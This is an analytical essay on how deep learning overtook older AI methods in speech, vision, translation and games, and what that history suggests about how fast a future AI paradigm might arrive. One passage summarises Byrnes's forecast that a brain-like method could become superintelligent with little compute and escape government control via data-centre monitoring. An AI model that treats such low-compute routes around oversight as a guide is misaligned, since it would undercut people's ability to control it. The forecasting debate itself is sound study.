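Clear cases of established companies ruined by deep learning in these years are hard to find. The obvious candidates mostly adopted the method themselves. IBM's Watson used no deep learning when it won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, but by 2016 its chief technology officer told Parloff that deep learning had augmented almost all of Watson's 30 or so services. SYSTRAN, which had sold translation software for decades, entered a neural system at WMT in 2017. Nuance, the best-known independent speech recognition company, was still valuable enough in 2022 that Microsoft bought it for almost $20 billion.

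By August 2016 Intel had missed the new market for deep learning hardware, though its processors still ran most of the world's servers. Researchers were training neural networks on Nvidia's graphics cards instead. That month Nvidia reported that quarterly revenue from data centres had more than doubled in a year, to $151 million, and attributed most of the growth to deep learning. Intel had just agreed to pay more than $400 million for Nervana Systems, a start-up that made deep learning technology.

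DeepMind, a newcomer to Go, overtook all the established programs. But it never tried to take their business, and the makers of Zen, one of those programs, were soon using neural networks too.

Koch and Peterson describe how government agencies and universities also lost their influence over what researchers worked on. Kenneth Church, who had directed language research at Baidu, told them that "NIST no longer matters". NIST, the American standards agency, had helped run many of the field's contests. They estimate that the US government spent over $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion.

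Deep learning probably displaced some companies, since small firms that sold hand-designed vision or speech software may have closed without attracting much attention. Large companies survived because they could join forces with the outsiders, who were mostly academics with a method but no product. The companies had the customers, data and computers that the method needed. A company that bought a research group could still lose its members, as Google did when Sutskever left in 2015 to help found OpenAI.

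### Counting the papers

Papers are better evidence than hiring announcements of how many researchers changed their work. For *Deep learning, deep change*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018) counted papers, starting with about 134,000 on computer science and machine learning from arXiv, a website where researchers post their work. They matched these to a second database to obtain citations and authors' institutions.

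They used an algorithm to find words that tended to occur in the same abstracts and group them into 28 topics, rather than choosing search terms in advance. Two of the topics concerned deep learning. Each word in a topic had a weight. A paper counted as deep learning if the weights of a deep learning topic's words in its abstract added up to at least half the largest weight in that topic. For example, if the largest weight were 0.4, an abstract with two words weighted 0.15 and 0.1 would qualify, because 0.25 is more than 0.2.

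By this measure, deep learning made up 3% of papers before 2012 and 15% afterwards. The rise was similar among the most cited papers. Deep learning's share grew most in computer vision and machine learning, but it rose in nearly every subject in the sample. Deep learning papers received 6.2 citations a year on average, compared with 2.5 for other papers.

These percentages are only a rough guide to adoption. The topics included the term "neural network", so some of the early 3% probably used older, smaller networks. The later 15% covers all of computer science, including fields like logic and computer networking where few people needed deep learning, so the share in vision was much higher. A paper could also qualify by discussing neural networks without using them.

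Klinger and colleagues then asked whether the same places stayed ahead. They measured specialisation by dividing deep learning's share of a place's papers by its share of papers worldwide. If deep learning makes up 30% of a place's papers and 15% of the world's, the place scores 2. China had the highest score among the leading countries, and its score was already high before 2012. Singapore, South Korea, Canada and the United States became more specialised, while most European countries that published heavily became less so.

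In a study of 451 regions, those that had specialised in deep learning before 2012 tended to do so afterwards, but the link was weak. With other factors held constant, a region one standard deviation above average before 2012 was about an eighth of a standard deviation higher afterwards. Regions did better when they had both related research and technology companies. This fits the movement of people between universities and firms, although the study could not show which caused which.

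Around 2012 the leading countries' share of highly cited deep learning papers fell suddenly, then rose again. This could mean newcomers had a brief opening before the strongest centres pulled ahead. However, the leading countries' share followed the same pattern in computer science as a whole, so growing use of the website may explain part of the change.

### Benchmarks and the narrowing of research

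Koch and Peterson looked more directly at what happened to the older methods by searching 90,000 papers, published between 1993 and 2018 in 14 leading AI venues, for keywords linked to five approaches. They then used a statistical model to estimate how fast papers on each approach were appearing and when that rate changed. The number of deep learning papers rose sharply in 2013, while output on the other approaches stayed roughly level.

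SVMs and their contemporaries thus lost share without a collapse in the number of papers. As a hypothetical example, if a method is the subject of 500 papers a year while the field grows from 2,000 papers a year to 8,000, its share falls from 25% to about 6%. The absence of a collapse also suggests that much of the growth in deep learning came from newcomers to the field. Some established groups did switch, as the Oxford and Amsterdam teams did at ImageNet within a year, but if most users of the older methods had switched and nobody had replaced them, the number of papers on those methods should have fallen.

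Koch and Peterson also interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government and used archives to explain why the field could change so fast. They begin with DARPA, the US military's research agency, which for decades had given leading AI researchers large grants with little checking of the results. In 1985 one of its managers, Allen Sears, proposed that groups compete for speech recognition grants by transcribing recordings they had not heard before, and then share their methods.

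In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical system from the company BBN, a hidden Markov model, narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University. It won decisively the next year, when five more teams took part. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but they could not easily dispute a count of correctly recognised words.

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks made the rapid switch possible for three reasons. By the time of AlexNet, researchers had spent 25 years learning to accept benchmark results as evidence. They could agree that 16.4% was a lower error than 26.2% without agreeing on a theory of vision. Newcomers could also join in without adopting a school's ideas about intelligence.

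They argue that the same habit then narrowed research. If reviewers mainly reward the highest score, the safest project is to make a small improvement to the current best system, and after 2012 that was nearly always a neural network. Other virtues, such as needing few examples or being easy to explain, counted for less. Early machine-learning papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which showed when a method learned from little data, whereas later papers mostly gave tables of final accuracy. Companies had a further reason to take what a scientist at Apple called "the path of least resistance" and stay with deep learning, because adding data and computers gave predictable gains.

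The evidence for the first half of this argument seems stronger. Benchmarks were already central in the 1990s and 2000s, when SVMs, decision trees, Bayesian models and neural networks all had substantial followings. So rewarding accuracy can't have narrowed the field by itself, and did so only when one method began to win almost everywhere. Koch and Peterson partly accept this, saying that limited data and computers had kept the earlier methods close together. They also write that other methods could not exploit graphics processors to the same extent, but the kernel machines that matched neural networks on speech in 2014 trained quickly on a single graphics processor.

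Tabular data offers some support for their view, since it had no equivalent of ImageNet and researchers kept using several families of methods. But boosted trees were also the more accurate method for most of that time, which is enough to explain why people kept using them.

Some researchers openly objected to the new standards. When Rahimi and Recht received an award in 2017 for their 2007 work on random features, they compared deep learning to alchemy, because people had learned to make it work without understanding why. LeCun replied that refusing to use a better method until somebody has a theory of it is like looking for lost keys only under the street light. By then few people doubted that neural networks worked, and the disagreement was about how to do research with them.

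### The lags compared

Each lag in the table starts from the first neural network result that beat the older method or, in translation, tied with it. The lags therefore exclude the years that neural networks took to become competitive.

| Field | First overtaking result | Most competitors | First large product | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 2009 on TIMIT, 2011 on Switchboard | No count, but four leading groups by 2012 | Google's Android phones, 2012 | To product: 2½ years from TIMIT, 1 year from Switchboard |
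| Image classification | ImageNet, October 2012 | 2013 | Google's photo search, May 2013 | To competitors: 1 year. To product: 7 months |
| Translation | WMT, 2015 | 2017 | Google Translate, 2016 | To competitors: 2 years. To product: 1 year |
| Chess | AlphaZero, December 2017 | No count, but Stockfish in August 2020 | Not applicable | To the leading program: under 3 years |
| Small tables | TabPFN, January 2025 | Not by September 2026 | None identified | Over 1½ years so far |
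| Web search | No agreed public result | Unknown | RankBrain, 2015 | 3 years after AlexNet |

The time teams took to switch depended partly on how easily the new part fitted into their existing system. Google's phone team could replace one component of its speech recogniser, while the voicemail team had to rebuild its whole system and took three years longer. Stockfish's developers needed a network that worked with their existing search, and AlphaZero's was too large and slow. Translation does not fit this pattern well, because Google replaced its whole system and still had a product about a year after the first tie at WMT. It probably moved quickly because the gain was large and it had its own chips to run the network.

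Trust in the benchmark seems to matter more for how quickly competitors switch methods than for how quickly products do. After AlexNet's clear win on ImageNet, other teams had little reason to wait. Speech groups trusted TIMIT less, and only results on harder recordings convinced most of them. Researchers who worked with tabular data had seen many neural networks beat tree-based models in one paper and lose to them in the next, which may be why they have been slow to believe the latest results.

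Researchers changing jobs shortened the lag most clearly in speech, where Dahl went from Hinton's laboratory to Microsoft within about a year of the first result. Google's photo search appeared two months after Google announced the purchase of Hinton's company. But groups could also switch without hiring anyone. The vision teams that caught up in 2013 had Krizhevsky's published code, and Stockfish's volunteers took their network from programs for Japanese chess.

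## What the episode supports in arguments about a future AI paradigm

People who cite deep learning as a precedent are usually arguing about what might replace large language models (LLMs), today's leading AI systems. Some researchers doubt that LLMs will ever become artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. If they are right, AGI will need a new method, and the rise of deep learning may suggest how fast that method could take over and how much warning there would be.

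### Two readings of the same history

One reading leads to an argument for surprise:

1. In 2011 most vision researchers paid little attention to neural networks.
2. A year later three people in Toronto, using graphics cards that cost about $1,000, beat the field's best methods by ten points. Most competitors switched within a year.
3. Some method that most researchers neglect today may be where neural networks were in 2011.
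4. So AI could change its main method within a few years, and the doubts of experts are weak evidence against this.

The other leads to an argument for gradual change:

1. Backpropagation was public by 1986, and banks used neural networks to read cheques in the 1990s.
2. The networks improved in public, first on digits and then on speech, before they won at ImageNet.
3. Microsoft and Google had them in products by August 2012, well before they had much effect on the economy.
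4. A new method would probably follow the same course, so there would be years of warning, and large companies would be among the first to use it.

The historical premises on both sides are mostly true. They seem to conflict because the history in the first argument begins just before AlexNet, while the history in the second begins in 1986. Both arguments are weak where they infer the future from the past.

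The argument for surprise rests on neural networks, a case chosen because they won. Many other methods were unpopular in 2011 and still are, so neglect is weak evidence of a method's prospects. The argument for gradual change rests on treating public evidence as a warning. In 2010 that evidence was mainly small gains on MNIST and TIMIT. Anyone who took every gain of that size as a sign of a coming upheaval would have had many false alarms, as the long series of papers on neural networks for tables later showed.

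### Seven years from AlexNet to mature tools

In one online exchange, a participant argued that a radically new method could not lead to AGI within about ten years. They said researchers and companies would first have to understand it, build on it and write software for it, and that these delays would add up.

Another participant replied that the next method should develop faster than deep learning, which took seven years to go from its breakthrough to mature tools and very large models. AlexNet appeared in 2012, Google's TensorFlow software in 2015, its rival PyTorch and Google's first chips for neural networks in 2016, and GPT-2, a language model with more than a billion weights, in 2019. The next method would start with trained people, data centres and investors already used to spending millions on a single model. The first participant partly accepted this, but still thought it more likely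 that AGI would come either soon from existing methods or later from a new one.

The record supports the claim that companies can move quickly. Google had a product based on image recognition seven months after AlexNet was presented, and a neural translation service about two years after its first encoder-decoder. But the seven years from AlexNet to GPT-2 began with a convincing result, so they don't show how long it takes to get one. They include time spent on discovery as well as on building tools, since GPT-2 depended on the Transformer, which was not invented until 2017. More engineers and chips would not necessarily have produced that idea much sooner.

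How much a new method could inherit also depends on the method itself. In a similar discussion, a sceptic objected that today's software is designed for today's networks. Some of it is more general, such as tools for running programs across many machines, and people already use JAX, a library popular in deep learning, for other calculations. In speech recognition, Google's voicemail team could reuse little and switched three years after its phone team. A new method could use existing data centres at once if it spent most of its time multiplying matrices, but otherwise it might have to wait for new chips.

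### "Technology X" and base rates

The debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano about AlphaGo began with Yudkowsky's comments on Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano expects gradual progress in fields where many people work and jumps mainly in neglected ones, a view he also applies to Go.

In a related thread, a commenter objected that this depends on where one draws the boundary of a field. When the Wright brothers began, many people were working on flight if balloons and airships count, but few were working on heavier-than-air machines. If a small group reached AGI through an unexpected "Technology X", a defender of Christiano's view could always say afterwards that few people had been working on X. The commenter added that X might not produce powerful AI immediately, but could cause a kink in the trend, like the start of deep learning, after which progress is much faster than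 anyone would have extrapolated.

Christiano replied that the same argument would apply to fusion reactors, solar panels and semiconductors. If it were sound, abrupt progress should be common across technology, and he thinks it is rare. In his view, new methods usually start out worse than old ones. In important fields, people notice them and invest heavily before they take the lead, so the change looks like two smooth curves crossing.

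Progress can speed up abruptly when a new method overtakes an old one, even if the best score doesn't jump. Suppose the old method scores 10 and gains 1 point a year, while the new one scores 2 and gains 3. They meet after four years, at 14, and from then on the best score rises three times as fast. Someone who extrapolated the old method's scores would have forecast the best score well for four years and increasingly badly afterwards. Speech recognition came close to this pattern, with a modest lead for the new method in 2011 followed by much faster improvement.

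The evidence on early investment is mixed. At ImageNet in 2012, only one of six teams used a deep network, and the multimillion-dollar bids came after the result. In translation, Google had a strong team working on neural networks before those networks became the leading method. This difference fits Christiano's claim that people anticipate changes better when more money is at stake, but it also fits the simpler explanation that by 2014 researchers had already seen deep networks succeed in vision.

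Christiano was not confident that change would be gradual. He gave about a 30% chance that AI would speed up the economy so abruptly that world output would double in one year without first doubling over four years. He also thought AI might well look fairly different within 20 years, though probably not within five.

### A new method that needs little compute

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, expects a much more sudden change than the rise of deep learning. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) he argues that LLMs will never reach AGI, and that a different method will lead to superintelligence, AI that reasons much better and faster than people in essentially every domain. His main evidence is the human brain. Its design must fit in a fairly small genome, yet people with that design invented farming, science and rockets. He infers that intelligence has a fairly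 simple core that nobody has found.

He guesses that training such a system would take about a thousandth of the compute that companies used for LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so this would be about 2 × 10²², which is still some 40,000 times what AlexNet needed. He thinks a single gaming graphics card might be enough, although he expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks.

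His other guess is that only 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate a system that seems irrelevant to AGI from superintelligence. For comparison, he cites an estimate of millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which LLMs cross the same gap. In calendar time he expects two years at most, and possibly a single training run. He gives several reasons:

- LLMs became useful early because they imitate human writing. A brain-like system would have to learn almost everything for itself, as AlphaZero did, so most of the difficult research would come before it did anything impressive.
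- Once it reached human level, its developers could easily make it larger and faster, or run many copies.
- Gradual progress requires some obstacle that takes a long time to remove. He can't think of one that would still allow impressive results but block superintelligence. If researchers got stuck, they could also consult about 100,000 existing papers on how the brain works.

Byrnes concludes from this that companies would probably not put the new method into products before it became superintelligent, and that governments could not control it by monitoring large data centres. He thinks it will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years. He doesn't rule out an early date, partly because deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012.

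That comparison supports Byrnes's point that an unpopular method can become dominant within about a decade, but not his figure of 0 to 30 person-years. Neural networks were already reading cheques and transcribing speech before 2012, so they had long been useful without being dominant. They also kept improving long after they became dominant, through several separate ideas, as Hernandez and Brown found. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes replies to similar evidence from LLMs by arguing that their long series of algorithmic improvements comes largely from their dependence on data and compute, which a brain-like system would not share. If so, deep learning is a poor guide to the change he predicts.

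Go is closer to what Byrnes has in mind. DeepMind's program went from beating the European champion to far beyond any human in about two years. If 15 to 20 people worked on it throughout, that is 30 to 40 person-years, just above his range. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can play itself millions of times and learn who won as soon as each game ends. Founding a company, one of Byrnes's examples of what AGI should manage, has no such rules and can't be practised that way.

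### The case for a slower change

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* accepts that LLMs may not be enough, but argues that change would probably be slower anyway. The commenter expects the important transition to take between six months and a few years, with some chance of about a decade.

The critic mainly argues that a weak version of a method comes before a good one. Researchers might combine the weak version with LLMs, or train it on much more human data than a brain ever receives, to get useful results sooner. Having a simple core would not prevent a method from developing this way. The critic thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, yet they took many years of work to develop.

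Inefficient versions would also need far more compute. If the finished method needs 2 × 10²² operations, a version a thousand times less efficient needs 2 × 10²⁵, about as much as training GPT-4 took. A large company could afford that, so the critic expects a system that automates much of AI research to appear on a large cluster more than a year before anyone trains a superintelligence on a gaming card.

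The critic uses Go to estimate how much further a system must improve after it reaches the level of a skilled human. Suppose a skilled player is 2 standard deviations above the average player and a strongly superhuman program is 7.5 above, so the gap is 5.5. AlphaZero gained roughly 2 to 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute. At a rate of 3, closing the gap takes 5.5 / 3 = 1.8 tenfold increases, or about 70 times as much compute. But the critic expects AI that matches the best humans to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase. If that rate applied to the whole gap, closing it would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute.

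Byrnes answered that he doubts imitation would help. A person who hears an unfamiliar statement asks what it means, whereas an LLM learns to repeat it, so adding learning by imitation might make a brain-like system worse. He suggested that LLMs correspond to the older Go programs and the new method to AlphaGo. The critic pointed out that this comparison supports the view that the change would be slower, because the older programs already played at a strong amateur level and AlphaGo took a year or two, with a large company's hardware, to overtake them.

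Another reader argued that evolution works in small steps, so the parts of the brain's algorithm must have been useful separately. Someone else replied that a person copying a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Neural networks, however, worked before every piece was in place. LeCun's small network was already useful, and AlexNet usually lost only a point or two of accuracy when one component was removed. This favours the first argument, but only for methods that resemble neural networks in this respect.

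The episode gives less support to the assumption that somebody will try the inefficient version as soon as they can afford it. A small laboratory could probably have trained AlexNet two to five years earlier, but none did because few people thought it was a good use of the compute.

### When might the next advance come?

Scott Alexander estimated the date from the spacing of past advances. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026) he answers people who think AGI needs a new method and conclude that it must be far away. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about T more. If the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval between two advances, the chance that the next one comes within t years is

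P = t / (t + T)

Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so T is 16. The chance reaches 50% at t = 16 and 25% at t = 16 / 3, or about five years. For an advance as large as LLMs, which he dates to 2017, T is 9 and the chance reaches 25% after three years. He thinks these forecasts are too late, if anything, because the number of researchers has grown so fast.

The formula is sensitive to the starting date. If deep learning began in 2006, when Hinton named it, the 25% point is almost seven years away, and if it began with the backpropagation paper of 1986, that point is more than thirteen years away. We can also test the rule on the previous advance on his list, the multi-layer perceptron of 1967. In 2005 the rule would have given 5 / (5 + 38), or a 12% chance of something new within five years, and by his dating deep learning did arrive in that period. One success for a 12% forecast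 is not much evidence for or against the rule. The estimate is best understood as a reason not to rule out a new paradigm within five years.

There is a larger gap between a new advance and AGI. By Alexander's own list, deep learning took twelve years to lead to a successful chatbot, in 2022, and needed the Transformer and further training techniques first. An equally large advance in 2031 might also be only a beginning. He replies that most of the five years between the Transformer and ChatGPT went on scaling up, and that laboratories already have the computers. Having the computers would save the time spent building data centres, but not the time spent finding further ideas.

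He also expects laboratories to ignore new methods while LLMs keep improving with scale. If LLMs stop improving, he thinks there will be a few months of confusion while laboratories try the proposals they already have, and then progress will continue. Object detection fits the first half of this prediction, since R-CNN won after a year in which the record had not improved. But the proposals were available in 2012 only because a small group had kept working on neural networks while they were unpopular. Choosing among proposals was also hard, as the detour through layer-by-layer pretraining showed.

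### What has changed since 2012

| | Around 2012 | More recently | Likely effect on a new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $44 million for Hinton's company | At least $20 billion on AI research by three companies in 2022 | More people search, but mostly near the current method |
| Compute for a leading model | 5 × 10¹⁷ operations (AlexNet) | 2 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4, 2022) | Much faster scaling once a laboratory is convinced |
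| Researchers | Few could train deep networks | A large trained workforce | Faster copying and improvement |
| Benchmarks | ImageNet was two years old | Many tests across many tasks | Earlier warning, if developers publish results |

The difference in compute is probably the most important. After AlexNet, the largest training runs took ten years to become about 40 million times bigger. A promising method could now get much of that increase within months, so the delay between a first convincing result and a very capable system may be shorter than it was for deep learning.

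The strongest reason to expect fewer surprises than in 2012 is that more money and more researchers make it less likely that a cheap and valuable idea has gone unnoticed. This reason is weaker than total spending and the number of researchers suggest, because a company that spends billions on LLMs is not necessarily searching for alternatives, and Koch and Peterson found that research had narrowed around deep learning. In 2025, TabPFN still overtook the established methods on small tabular datasets with a modest amount of compute.

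Benchmarks could give warning only if the new method scored well enough for people to notice. Byrnes expects the method he has in mind to do worse than LLMs at almost everything until shortly before it surpasses them. Developers may also keep results to themselves. Christiano acknowledged that a company might put 20 person-years into a project before announcing it, in which case outsiders would see a jump where its own staff had seen steady progress.

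### A change of method and a jump in general ability

AlexNet did better than the older systems at image classification, but it could not transcribe a sentence or play Go. Researchers needed several more years and further inventions, such as attention and back-translation, to get comparable results on other tasks. Comparable results on small tabular datasets took until about 2025.

Because the overtakes came in different years, AI as a whole improved more smoothly than any one field. Suppose a new method brings five years of progress at once to each of ten equally important fields. If one field changes each year, the average gains an extra half year of progress annually, whereas if all ten change together, it jumps by five years. The sudden general progress Byrnes predicts requires something like the second case, in which one system becomes much better at nearly everything at about the same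 time. Deep learning spread field by field, which shows that researchers can replace their main method quickly but not that a single system can quickly gain general ability.

This doesn't rule out the second case. A method that learned new tasks by itself would not need a separate group of researchers to adapt it to each field. That adaptation accounts for much of the delay between deep learning's successes in speech, images and translation. But the evidence for such a method has to come from elsewhere, such as the brain or the behaviour of current systems.

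### One episode counted several times

Neural networks' successes in speech, images, translation, Go and chess were closely connected, so they don't amount to five independent cases. Hinton's students worked on both speech and images, and Sutskever helped build AlexNet, Google's translation network and an early network for Go. The fields also shared graphics processors and many of the same techniques, and success in one persuaded people to try the next.

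Statisticians have a formula for how much correlated cases are worth. If n cases have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information about an average as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With five fields and an invented correlation of 0.8, this is 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2. The true correlation is unknown, and the formula is only a rough analogy here, but the history is probably much closer to one case than to five.

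Statistical speech recognisers overtook rule-based ones in the late 1980s. This is a second case, but it happened in the same research community, and people also remember it because the newcomer won. Estimating how often a neglected method takes over would require a list of all the methods that looked about as promising as neural networks did in 1990 or 2005, including those that failed.
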